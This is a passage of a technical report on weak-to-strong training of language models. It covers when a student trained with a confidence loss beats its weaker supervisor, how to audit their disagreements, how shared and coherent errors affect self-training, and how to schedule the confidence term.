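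Even if the student's agreement falls more on the supervisor's mistakes ($a_W$) than on its correct answers ($a_R$), the student may not become more accurate, because the supervisor is usually right. If the supervisor is right 70% of the time, each point of agreement lost on its correct answers lowers the student's accuracy by 0.7 points, while each point lost on its mistakes raises it by only 0.3. The student therefore benefits only if $a_W$ falls more than 2.3 times as much as $a_R$. With a supervisor that is right 85% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 5.7. The rise in median PGR for the largest students implies that they met this condition on most tasks, whereas the smaller students generally did not.

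Because the measurement compares two finished students, it also cannot show whether the student gave a wrong answer from the start or learned it during training. Finding out would require saving the student's predictions before the confidence term takes effect and tracking the same examples to the end of training.

One side experiment removed most of the disagreements by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the supervisor's answer and asked for the student's opinion, which made the answer trivial to copy. Average PGR fell from roughly 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from roughly 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The confidence loss reinforces the student's own answers, so it helps very little when the student just copies the supervisor.

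Later comparisons are less favorable to the confidence loss. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, compared it with plain finetuning on two tasks that involve choosing the better of two replies, using six pairs of GPT-2 and Qwen models for each. On the helpfulness data, where students scored 66% to 69%, the confidence loss gave higher scores with all six pairs, by up to 1.7 points. On the harmlessness data, where they scored 93% to 96%, it gave lower scores with five of the six, by at most 0.4 points. Most of these differences are small enough to be noise, and Xu and colleagues add that the warm-up needs careful tuning.

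### Errors that the student and supervisor share

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) examine the four cases more closely in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion and trained all 12 pairs with the confidence loss on 15 of the tasks that Burns and colleagues used. They then sorted the test examples by whether the supervisor was right and whether the same strong model was right after finetuning on correct labels.

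The weak-to-strong student answered 71.9% of examples correctly when its supervisor was wrong and the model trained on correct labels was right. It inherited the supervisor's error on the rest. When the supervisor was right and that model was wrong, the student answered 42.2% correctly.

Those 57.8% are probably mostly the student's own errors, since a mistake that survives finetuning on correct labels is likely to come from pretraining. Goel and colleagues also observe that students returned to their initial answers more often on new examples than on training examples. However, every student in the comparison trained with the confidence loss, so the figure doesn't show how much of the damage the loss caused. The group also contains only examples that a well-trained strong model gets wrong, which any student would struggle with.

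The relevant disagreements are the ones that remain when the confidence term takes effect, after the student has learned something from the weak labels. Before training, the students averaged 75.1% and their supervisors 79.2%. On yes-or-no tasks, the untrained students were therefore wrong in more than half of the disagreements, and locking in their answers would have been about four points less accurate than copying the supervisors. After training, the students averaged 82.5%.

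Goel and colleagues also asked whether similarity between the two models predicts the gain from training. Their measure compares how often two models agree with how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

The similarity measure is 0 for models whose errors are unrelated and rises as they make more of the same mistakes. This version uses only the models' answers, in place of the probabilities used in the full version. Lower similarity went with larger gains (correlation −0.85), but the correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student.

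Similarity between student and supervisor is a poor substitute for counting who is right when they disagree, as the two students in the first table show. Student A agrees with the supervisor on 70% of examples, where independent errors would give 62%, so its $\kappa$ is 0.21. Student B agrees on 66%, where independent errors would give 54%, so its $\kappa$ is 0.26. The $\kappa$ values are close, but one student gains 100 examples and the other loses 100.

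Shared errors limit how much a more selective method could achieve. Suppose Student A kept its score of 800 but its errors were unrelated to the supervisor's. Both would then be wrong on only 60 examples instead of 100. Reinforcing the student everywhere would still gain 100, but a method that always picked whichever of the two was right would reach 940 instead of 900. On the examples where both are wrong, the weak label and the student's own answer favor the same wrong answer, so the confidence term only makes the student more confident in it. If the correct answer is "yes", the weak label is 0.3 and the student leans to "no", a mixing weight of 0.5 lowers the target from 0.3 to 0.15.

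Language models often make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of 130 models grew more alike with capability, even between models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% for random choices. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choices. Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size, so a supervisor from a different model family should leave fewer mistakes that neither it nor the student can correct.

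### Auditing the disagreements

The most direct way to find out who wins is to look at a sample of disagreements and obtain correct answers for them. The following procedure fits the confidence loss:

1. Train the student on weak labels alone, up to the point where the confidence term would start.
2. Run the student and the supervisor on examples from the same task that the student has not trained on, and keep the ones on which they disagree. If the planned mixing weight is below 0.5, keep only those whose weak label falls within the range where the student's answer would survive.
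3. Draw a random sample and have a trusted person label it, without showing which model gave which answer.
4. Count how often the student is right.

Sampling only disagreements saves most of the labelling. If the student and supervisor disagree on 30% of examples, a random sample would need about 333 labels to include 100 disagreements, and the other 233 wouldn't help determine which model is right more often.

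Suppose the student is right in 65 of 100 disagreements. The usual approximation for a 95% interval is

$$r \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r(1-r)}{n}}$$

which gives about 56% to 74%. The whole interval lies above one half, so the student's answers deserve some reinforcement. The size of the benefit is much less certain. With disagreement on 30% of examples, the estimated gain over copying is 9 points, but the interval runs from about 3 to 15. A result of 55 out of 100 would settle nothing, because its interval runs from 45% to 65%. At a rate of 55%, it takes about 380 labels to bring the lower end of the interval up to one half.

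The student can be right in most disagreements overall but wrong in most of those within one group. For example, its 65 correct answers might consist of 45 out of 50 on short reviews and 20 out of 50 on long ones. Training it on its own answers everywhere would then raise the overall score but reinforce many of its mistakes on long reviews. With only 50 examples, the interval for its accuracy on long reviews runs from 26% to 54%, so the next labels should go to long reviews. It also helps to separate the cases where the student answers "yes" from those where it answers "no", since a student that leans towards one answer will be right in most disagreements of one kind and wrong in most of the other. How far the student's mistakes spread depends on a separate question, whether they follow a pattern.

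The trusted labels will contain some mistakes too. If the labeller errs at random on 10% of examples, a true rate of 65% shows up as 62%, so random mistakes only make the result look closer to a tie. Mistakes that the labeller shares with one of the models are worse, because they count as wins for that model. Labelling a small sample of the examples on which the models agree is also useful, because it gives an estimate of how many errors they share, which can't be estimated from disagreements alone.

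### Choosing the student's label one question at a time

An audit gives one rate for a whole group of examples. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* instead chooses between the student's label and the weak supervisor's label for each question. Lang, Huang and Li trained the student to predict whether its own answer is correct, using its answers to science questions from the public dataset ARC, which they marked against the correct ones. On the target task, they used the student's label wherever the predicted probability of being correct was above 0.8. Elsewhere they used the weak label, after averaging it with the labels of similar questions.

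They tested the method with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen student on science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading questions (CosmosQA). The table gives the PGR in per cent.

| Supervisor | Task | Plain finetuning | Confidence loss | Selective method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 35.2 |
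| Qwen 1.8B | SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.7 |
| Qwen 1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 44.6 |

The BoolQ result with the GPT-2 supervisor is the clearest failure of the confidence loss here. The supervisor scored 64.9%, while the student scored 65.9% with plain finetuning and 62.2% with the confidence loss. A student that scores below its supervisor on a yes-or-no task must be wrong in more than half of their disagreements. The gap between the models was very wide, so using a large student is not enough to prevent this. The same loss worked well on BoolQ with the better supervisor, which suggests that the quality of the early training also matters, although the paper does not separate the student's own errors from those it inherited from the supervisor.

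Part of the selective method's advantage comes from the extra labelled data. In a control run with the Qwen supervisor, Lang, Huang and Li trained the student on the same ARC questions but did not use its predictions to choose labels. The extra data alone raised PGR on SciQ from 44.8% to 64.4%. Choosing and averaging labels added another 6 points on SciQ, 8 on BoolQ and 15 on CosmosQA.

The method also depends on whether the student can still predict its own correctness on a new task. The usual measure is the AUROC, which here is the chance that a question the student answers correctly gets a higher prediction than one it answers wrongly. Random guessing scores 50%. After training on ARC alone, the student scored 89% on SciQ and about 80% on BoolQ and CosmosQA, but only 48% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K, so its predictions there were useless for deciding whose label to use.

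The four cases also call for comparing the student's reliability with the supervisor's, which a threshold of 0.8 doesn't quite do. If the student is 85% likely to be right and the supervisor is 95% likely to be right, the supervisor's label should still be used. This comparison requires an estimate of the supervisor's reliability, which Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, obtain from the supervisor's internal activations. They trained a small network on a labelled dataset to predict from these activations whether a weak label is correct, then applied it to other datasets without labels. The student trained only on the weak labels with the highest predicted reliability.

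On five multiple-choice datasets, a 13-billion-parameter student with a 1-billion-parameter supervisor averaged 74.7% when trained on randomly chosen weak labels, 75.1% when trained on weak labels selected by the supervisor's confidence, 80.9% when trained on those selected by the network, and 81.2% when trained on correct labels. The network transferred well between datasets with the same question format but got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. This method never uses the student's answers as targets, so it is a reasonable alternative when an audit finds that the supervisor is right in most disagreements.

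### When there are no trusted labels

The models' predictions cannot show whether the student or the supervisor is right unless there are correct answers to compare them with. On a yes-or-no task, the models' outputs would be the same if the correct answers were reversed, as in the one-example calculation. If the opposite answer were correct in all 300 disagreements between Student A and its supervisor, reinforcing the student would lose 100 examples instead of gaining 100.

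Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a more general result for linear students trained with squared error. They construct two situations with the same inputs, supervisor and student but different correct answers. The student's mean squared error is 1 higher than its supervisor's in the first situation and 3 lower in the second. This is because the student cannot represent one component of the supervisor's predictions and drops it, and that component is correct in the first situation but an error in the second. Without access to correct answers, any procedure for judging whether training helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two situations, even with unlimited unlabelled data. The proof does not cover finetuned language models, but the yes-or-no argument above applies to any model.

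A larger disagreement with the supervisor also doesn't reliably indicate a better student. Student B disagrees with its supervisor more than Student A does and is worse, even though a large disagreement looks like a good sign under the guarantee that Yao and colleagues proved. Xu and colleagues prove a similar bound without assuming convexity, but their bound adds a remainder that depends partly on the student's distance from the correct answers, so nobody can calculate the remainder without those answers.

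Asking other models to label the disagreements helps only if their errors differ from the student's. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself because it marks the mistakes they share as correct. It underrates more accurate models because it marks their correct answers as wrong when its own answer is wrong. A vote among many models has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

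"No trusted labels" often means that labels are too expensive for training. An audit needs only about a hundred, so it may be worth paying several experts to spend hours on each one, or running the experiment that a question asks about. If that is impossible, the next best option is to audit a related task whose answers someone can check. The related task should have the same question format, because both label-selection methods transferred badly to unfamiliar formats. The result is still a guess about the real task. Without either audit, the cautious choice is to leave out the confidence term, or to keep its weight low enough that a confident supervisor can still overturn the student.

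## Checking whether the student's mistakes share a pattern

Two students can be wrong in the same number of disagreements but pose different risks. Suppose an audit finds each student wrong on 35 of 100 reviews. The first makes mistakes that have little in common, such as missing some sarcasm, misreading a double negative and misunderstanding a brand name. The second calls nearly every story about a refund negative. The confidence term trains both students on their own answers, and each update changes parameters that the student uses for every review. The first student's mistakes shift those parameters in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the second student's mistakes shift them in the same direction. Training therefore strengthens the second student's misconception and extends it to refund stories the student has not seen.

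Error coherence is the degree to which wrong labels on different examples push the parameters in the same direction. It can matter more than the number of wrong labels.

### Why scattered errors cancel

The fullest account of error coherence comes from *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, in which Wilson, Huang and Huang study majority-vote rewards. Repeated training on a single question can make a wrong majority answer permanent, but a batch contains many questions, and their gradients add up to one update. The researchers compare the update from majority-vote rewards, $G_{\text{vote}}$, with the update that correct answers would have produced from the same responses, $G_{\text{correct}}$. They split the first into a part that lies along the second and a part at right angles to it:

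$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{correct}} + E_\perp$$

The number $\lambda$ is the shrinkage. At 0.1, the model moves 90% as far in the correct direction as it should, much as if the learning rate were slightly lower. The vector $E_\perp$ is the misdirection, which moves the model somewhere that correct answers would not. Write $R$ for the length of $E_\perp$ divided by the length of $G_{\text{correct}}$. The cosine of the angle between the two updates (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle, −1 for opposite directions) is then

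$$\cos(G_{\text{vote}}, G_{\text{correct}}) = \frac{1-\lambda}{\sqrt{(1-\lambda)^2+R^2}}$$

Shrinkage alone leaves the direction intact unless $\lambda$ exceeds 1, in which case the update points backwards.

How much misdirection survives in a large batch depends on how vectors add. If $n$ vectors have a typical length $s$ and an average pairwise alignment $\rho$, their sum has length

$$s\sqrt{n\,\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)}$$

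The sum grows with the square root of $n$ when $\rho$ is 0, but in proportion to $n$ when $\rho$ is positive and $n$ is well above $1/\rho$. Gradients from correct answers share a direction, so their sum eventually outgrows the sum of gradients from unrelated errors.

Applying this to both sums gives the formula for misdirection. Let $B$ be the number of questions in the batch, $\varepsilon$ the share of them with a wrong majority answer, and $k=\varepsilon B$ the number of such questions. Let $s_e$ and $\rho_e$ be the typical length and average alignment of the misdirecting errors, and $s_g$ and $\rho_g$ the same quantities for the gradients from correct answers. Then

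$$R = \frac{s_e\,\sqrt{k\,\big(1+(k-1)\,\rho_e\big)}}{s_g\,\sqrt{B\,\big(1+(B-1)\,\rho_g\big)}}$$

If $\rho_e$ is 0, the misdirection shrinks to zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. If $\rho_e$ is positive, $R$ approaches $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, and no batch size can reduce it below that limit.

The table applies the formula to a case in which 30% of majority answers are wrong, the errors are as long as the correct gradients, and $\rho_g$ is 0.02.

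| Questions per batch | $R$ with unrelated errors ($\rho_e=0$) | $R$ with $\rho_e=0.02$ | $R$ with $\rho_e=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The three cases are hard to tell apart in a batch of 10. In a batch of 1,000, if there is no shrinkage, unrelated errors turn the update by about 7 degrees and strongly aligned errors turn it by about 34 degrees.

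Randomly flipped labels are the extreme case of unrelated errors. If each response's reward of 0 or 1 flips with probability $\varepsilon$, a reward of $r$ becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)r+\varepsilon$ on average. The training method subtracts the average reward for the question, which removes the constant $\varepsilon$. The expected update is therefore $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the correct one, so flipping 30% of the rewards makes it 40% as large but doesn't change its direction.

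### What happened with majority votes on mathematics problems

To compare the two updates, Wilson, Huang and Huang stored a compressed gradient for each response a model gave to mathematics problems. They could then compute the update that any set of rewards would have produced from the same responses. Even two updates that both use correct answers point in somewhat different directions if they come from different questions, because most of a gradient is particular to its question. The fair comparison is therefore between halves of the data. Let $X$ be the cosine between the majority-vote update on one half and the correct-label update on the other, $Y$ the cosine between two correct-label updates, and $Z$ the cosine between two majority-vote updates. The ratio

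$$c = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

estimates what the cosine would be without the noise from sampling questions. On five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, $c$ was between 1.00 and 1.01, and every 95% interval included 1. The estimates are less exact than they look. The interval for one Llama model reaches down to 0.92, which would be an angle of 23 degrees.

A wrong label had very little influence even on its own question. In batches of 64 or 128 questions, a question's own gradient caused between 0.09% and 0.83% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the other questions caused the rest. Among 76 questions with a wrong majority answer in the first training batch of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the majority-vote update still made correct answers more likely on 82%, to a first approximation. He et al. also saw gains after training on wrong majorities.

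The figure of under 1% depends on the batch size. With 8 questions per batch, the own share was 3% and 10% on two Qwen models and 30% on a Llama model. Training in small batches gives each wrong label more influence on its own example, but successive small steps add up, which restores some of the cancelling.

The clearest evidence that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate comes from deliberately corrupted labels. The researchers flipped some of the correct rewards on the same responses from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, either at random or by a rule. The rule marked the longest correct responses as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right.

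| Share of rewards flipped | $c$ with random flips | $c$ with flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push the estimate above 1, and the result for random flips at 30% is too noisy for an interval. With random flips, the update kept its direction at every rate, but the rule turned it almost to a right angle at 20% and slightly backwards at 30%. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of these responses, and its errors were about as unrelated to one another as those of a random reward.

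The main comparison excludes questions on which all 16 responses are wrong, because they give no gradient under correct rewards. This leaves out some of the worst cases, since a majority vote can still reward the most common mistake on those questions. When the researchers included all 256 questions of a batch, $c$ barely changed, at 0.985, but the misdirection $R$ rose from 0.43 to 0.75. The extra errors were substantial in the batch the model trained on, though they would mostly cancel in a larger one.

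### Why correct labels still win

The updates match closely at one point in training, with the model's parameters fixed, but this does not make two whole training runs equivalent. Wilson, Huang and Huang trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model twice on the same questions, once with majority-vote rewards and once with rewards based on correct labels, and tested it on 500 held-out problems after 20 steps. The accuracy of a single response rose by 24 points with majority-vote rewards and 26 with correct labels. The accuracy of a majority vote over 64 responses rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with majority-vote rewards, but to 84.5% with correct labels. Training on its own majority answers mostly made the model give its most common answer more reliably, while training on correct labels changed its most common answer far more often.

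Doubling the batch did not close the gap, so unrelated errors within a batch are probably not the cause. Errors may instead build up from one step to the next. Over nine steps, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for the correct-label gradients. By the growth formula, at a cosine of 0.03 the shared part of the errors outgrows the unrelated part after about 33 steps, but the runs lasted only 26. A longer run on the same questions could therefore look worse than these did.

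The labels also had to come from the current model. At step 20, the researchers relabelled the model's responses with the majority answers it gave before training. These older answers were correct on 33% of questions, close to the 35% for the current model's majority answers, but they delivered only 63% of the correct-label update, compared with 98% for the current answers. Freezing the student's early answers to stop them from drifting may therefore weaken the update more than their accuracy suggests.

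The training runs used a single model, and none of these measurements involved the auxiliary confidence loss. Mistakes may also do more harm in yes-or-no tasks, because a student that leans towards "no" keeps making the same mistake, while wrong answers to mathematics problems can differ from question to question.

### When self-training corrects its own mistakes

Older theorems explain how training on wrong pseudo-labels can reduce the number of mistakes, and their assumptions show where this stops working. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) considers a student that fits pseudo-labels while also giving the same answer to inputs that differ only slightly, such as two crops of one photograph. Two inputs are neighbours if small alterations could make them identical. The key assumption, called expansion, is that the neighbours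 of any small enough set of examples within a class make up at least $c$ times as much of the class as the set does.

Suppose the pseudo-labels get a small set wrong. By expansion, most of the set's neighbours lie outside it and have correct labels. To keep the wrong labels, the student would have to treat near-identical inputs differently or give up many correct labels, and both cost more than dropping the mistakes. If the pseudo-labels are wrong on less than a third of every class and $c$ is above 3, the best student satisfies

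$$\text{student error} \le \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{pseudo-label error} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the share of inputs whose correct label can change under a small alteration. With $c$ at 5 and $\mu$ at 0, the student makes at most half as many errors as its labels contain.

A misconception violates the expansion assumption. The neighbours of a refund story are mostly other refund stories, which the student also mislabels. The mislabelled set has few correctly labelled neighbours, so $c$ falls towards 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The confidence loss also lacks the term that rewards consistent answers to similar inputs, so even scattered mistakes get less correction than the theorem guarantees.

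Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020) show in *Self-Training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* that self-training can remove one kind of shared mistake. A spurious feature correlates with the correct answer in some data without determining it, as the word "refund" does with complaints. They study a linear classifier that learned to use such a feature from labelled data and then trains on unlabelled data in which the feature has no relation to the answer. If the classifier starts out reasonably accurate, training it to be more confident makes it stop using the spurious feature.

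A short calculation with the report's own confidence term shows why. Let the student's logit be a core part plus $w x$, where $x$ is the spurious feature, normally distributed with variance $v$ and independent of everything else. If the student trains only on its own hardened predictions, with a threshold of 1/2, the slope of the average loss with respect to $w$ is

$$v\,w\,\big(\mathbb{E}[f(1-f)] - p(0)\big)$$

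where $p(0)$ is the density of logits at the threshold. Training shrinks $w$ whenever the bracket is positive, which happens when few predictions sit near the threshold. For example, if the logits centre on 2 for positive reviews and −2 for negative ones, with a standard deviation of 1, the student is right 98% of the time. The first term is then about 0.12 and the second about 0.05, so $w$ shrinks. The spurious feature only adds noise to answers that the core features have already settled, and the student becomes more confident by ignoring it.

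The independence assumption fails here. If most refund stories in the unlabelled reviews are complaints, the word "refund" remains a useful clue, and self-training does not push the student to stop using it. The student then keeps misclassifying the few refund stories from satisfied customers. A poor start can also make the method fail because, as Chen and colleagues note, the objective has bad solutions that rely on the spurious feature.

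### A model that got worse on its own majority answers

Chart reading allows a stricter test of these ideas because the program that draws each chart can also compute the correct answer. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) drew each set of data in eight visual styles, asked the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-VL the same question about every drawing, and used the majority answer as a label. They finetuned the model on 250 of these labels in three passes, using bar, grouped-bar, stacked-bar, line and scatter charts. They used pie charts and charts with a logarithmic axis only for testing.

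Before finetuning, the model answered about 64% of questions correctly from one drawing and 70% by majority vote over eight drawings. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five finetuning runs on three sets of charts.

| Run | Trained types, one drawing | Trained types, majority of eight | Untrained types, one drawing | Untrained types, majority of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
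| Set 1, first seed | −3.8 | −6.4 | −18.8 | −27.2 |
| Set 1, second seed | +0.6 | −4.4 | −10.5 | −18.8 |
| Set 1, third seed | +1.0 | −3.6 | −8.4 | −10.4 |
| Set 2 | −11.4 | −21.2 | −12.8 | −24.0 |
| Set 3 | −5.1 | −10.4 | −12.1 | −18.5 |

The model's repeated answers also agreed with each other more often on the untrained types, while its accuracy on them fell. Khanbayov and Kurban attribute the losses to training that reinforced wrong majority answers, notably on scatter charts.

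Some of the evidence fits error coherence. Wrong majorities clustered by chart type, so they probably share a cause. For a smaller model in the same study, scatter charts accounted for 150 of 215 wrong majorities, and they were also the trained type on which the finetuned model's majority was most often wrong. The setup also lacked much of what helped in the mathematics runs, because the model saw few examples, saw them repeatedly, and had no fresh labels as it changed. The theorem of Wei and colleagues also fits this explanation, since redrawing a chart creates neighbours, which help only if the model reads most of them correctly.

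The pattern of losses fits the coherence explanation less well. Pie and logarithmic charts lost the most accuracy in every run, although few of their majority answers were wrong at the start. A shared error can spread through the parameters to other chart types, but that alone does not explain why it would do more harm there than on the types it came from. Coherence predicts the most damage on scatter charts, but their accuracy, which started between 20% and 32%, stayed roughly level in three of the five runs and fell to between 0% and 6% in the other two.

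Ordinary forgetting is a serious alternative explanation for the losses. Finetuning on 250 examples of five chart types could weaken a model's reading of other types even if every label were correct, and Khanbayov and Kurban report no run with correct labels. Two more runs would do much to settle the question, one with correct labels and one with the same number of wrong labels scattered at random. If the losses appeared only when the model trained on its own wrong majority answers, the coherence of those mistakes would be the likely cause. The study is good evidence that training a model on its own majority answers can make it worse, but only weak evidence about why. Khanbayov and Kurban also note that Kaya and colleagues reported gains on nine benchmarks from a similar method with natural images.

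### When the supervisor's mistakes share the pattern

In weak-to-strong training, the mistake that the student's errors share may come from the supervisor. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied this with image classifiers. In their Waterbirds data, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. These typical images form the majority group. Images with mismatched backgrounds form the minority group, which makes up 5% of the original training set.

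They prove a result for linear models with plentiful unlabelled data. Let $\ell$ be the minority share in the supervisor's training data, $u$ the share in the student's data and $t$ the share in the test data. When the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, the spurious correlation adds error in proportion to

$$(t-\ell)^2 \ \text{for the supervisor}, \qquad (u-\ell)^2 \ \text{for the student}$$

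Balancing the student's data can therefore hurt. With $\ell$ at 0.05 and $t$ at 0.5, a student that also trains on 5% minority images avoids this error entirely, while a student trained on balanced data has as much of it as its supervisor. Intuitively, the supervisor's labels are mostly wrong on mismatched images, so a student trained on balanced data sees many more of those mistakes. In experiments on four image datasets, the student's advantage over a biased supervisor also tended to shrink as its data became more balanced.

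Liu and colleagues then looked at which examples such a student was most confident about after training on balanced data. On three datasets, almost all of these examples came from the majority group, and both models nearly always labelled them correctly. Selecting for high confidence kept the easy images and left out the ones with the shared mistake, so checking only confident examples would make the labels look almost perfect.

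Their remedy retrains the student on its most confident examples, between 20% and 60% of the data when the supervisor is biased. The labels still come from the supervisor, so this is not self-training, but the student's confidence determines which labels are used. The remedy also replaces the usual cross-entropy loss with generalized cross-entropy, which is $(1-p^q)/q$ for a label to which the student gives probability $p$. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. With $q$ at 0.7, a label that the student considers 10% likely has about a fifth of its normal influence. This limits the harm from the supervisor's errors, but it also makes the supervisor's correct labels less effective at correcting the student's mistakes.

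Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues also ran the confidence loss, tuning the mixing weight between 0.2 and 0.8, and reported how far it fell short of retraining. Subtracting those differences gives the following relative improvements over plain finetuning.

| Supervisor's data | Student's data | Accuracy measured on | Retraining | Confidence loss |
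|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5% minority | All groups | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| Balanced | 5% minority | Worst group | 10.1% | 6.2% |
| 5% minority | Balanced | All groups | 7.7% | 1.8% |
| 5% minority | Balanced | Worst group | 32.2% | 28.7% |

Retraining performed best in every comparison. But the last row shows that the confidence loss also raised accuracy on the worst group by more than a quarter when the supervisor was biased, probably because the student relied less on backgrounds than the supervisor did and so gave better answers on mismatched images. The student's data in that case were balanced, and Chen and colleagues also expect self-training to drop a spurious feature when the data are balanced. Shared mistakes therefore favor the confidence loss if they are in the weak labels, but count against it if they are in the student's own answers.

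### Testing audited mistakes for a pattern

If an audit of 100 disagreements finds that the student is right in 65, the other 35 are known mistakes. The simplest test for a pattern is to sort them by anything that might connect them, such as topic, length, source or the direction of the mistake. If 10 of the 100 disagreements concern refunds, about 3 or 4 of the 35 mistakes should concern refunds by chance. Nine or ten would be a clear pattern. Trying dozens of categories will turn up a few smaller clusters by luck, so a suspected pattern needs checking on newly labelled examples.

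Some patterns are hard for a person to see, and gradients may reveal them. For the confidence loss, let $h_i$ be the student's hardened prediction on example $i$, $y_i$ the correct answer and $z_i$ the logit. Using the student's prediction in place of the correct answer changes the update by $\alpha v_i$, where

$$v_i = (h_i-y_i)\,\nabla z_i$$

This is zero when the student is right. Two wrong "no" answers reinforce each other if an update that lowers one logit also lowers the other. Rearranging the growth formula gives the average alignment of $n$ mistakes:

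$$\rho_e = \frac{1}{n-1}\left(\frac{\|\sum_i v_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}-1\right)$$

With 35 mistakes, the fraction inside the brackets is 1 if the mistakes are unrelated and 4.4 if their average alignment is 0.1. Repeating the calculation with the sign of each $v_i$ chosen at random shows how large the fraction can get by chance.

No alignment value is a safe cut-off, because the size of the errors and whether they work against the correct direction also matter. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, the errors of an off-the-shelf reward model had an alignment of 0.054 and barely changed the update's direction, with $c$ at 0.98. Flipping 30% of the rewards by length produced errors with a lower alignment, 0.042, but reversed the update.

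A more direct test measures whether training on some of the mistakes makes the others worse. The known mistakes are split in half, and a copy of the student is trained for a few small steps on its own wrong answers to one half. If its logits on the other half also move further from the correct answers, and move more than they do after the same number of steps with randomly chosen labels, the mistakes reinforce each other. With only 17 or 18 mistakes in each half, the result will be rough, but averaging over many random splits makes it steadier. The test follows from the theory, but none of the studies above tried it on a student trained with the confidence loss.

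All of these tests need correct answers, because the gradients from correct labels share a direction too. A student that disagrees with its supervisor in a consistent way may have a misconception or may have understood something the supervisor missed. If the audit finds a shared mistake that the supervisor does not also make, the confidence term can be switched off for that kind of example, so that the student trains on the weak labels alone.

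## Choosing when the confidence term starts

The confidence term reinforces whatever answers the student has when the term takes effect, so its timing determines which mistakes last. A warm-up, during which the mixing weight $\alpha$ is zero or still rising, only sets when the student's answers become hard to change. It does not separate good answers from bad ones, so it works best if most of the answers are right by then.

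### A timetable for the standard schedule

Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ linearly from 0 over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The one-example calculation turns this schedule into a set of deadlines. Suppose the weak label gives "yes" a probability $w$ above 1/2 and the student leans towards "no". With a fixed threshold of 1/2, the student keeps its "no" once $\alpha$ passes $1-1/(2w)$. If $\alpha$ rises evenly to $\alpha_{\max}$ over a share $r$ of training, it gets there after a share

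$$t(w) = \frac{r}{\alpha_{\max}}\left(1-\frac{1}{2w}\right)$$

The table applies the formula to the schedule of Burns and colleagues. The deadlines are a calculation from the loss, not a published result.

| Weak label $w$ | $\alpha$ at which the student's answer locks | Share of training, $\alpha$ ending at 0.5 | Share of training, $\alpha$ ending at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 6.7% | 4.4% |
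| 0.8 | 0.375 | 15% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.474 | 18.9% | 12.6% |

In practice the deadline comes somewhat earlier, because the confidence term slows a correction before it prevents one.

As the weight on the confidence term gradually increases, the least confident weak labels lose influence over the student first. This order makes sense if the supervisor is well calibrated, because the labels most likely to be right then have the most time to correct the student. A sudden switch from 0 to the final weight would give every label the same amount of time, which is no worse if the supervisor's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy.

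The final weight and the length of the ramp can't be set independently, because both affect the deadlines. Raising the final weight from 0.5 to 0.75 makes every deadline a third earlier, so an experiment that changes only the final weight also changes the timing. A ramp over 30% of training with a final weight of 0.75 has the same deadlines as a ramp over 20% with a final weight of 0.5.

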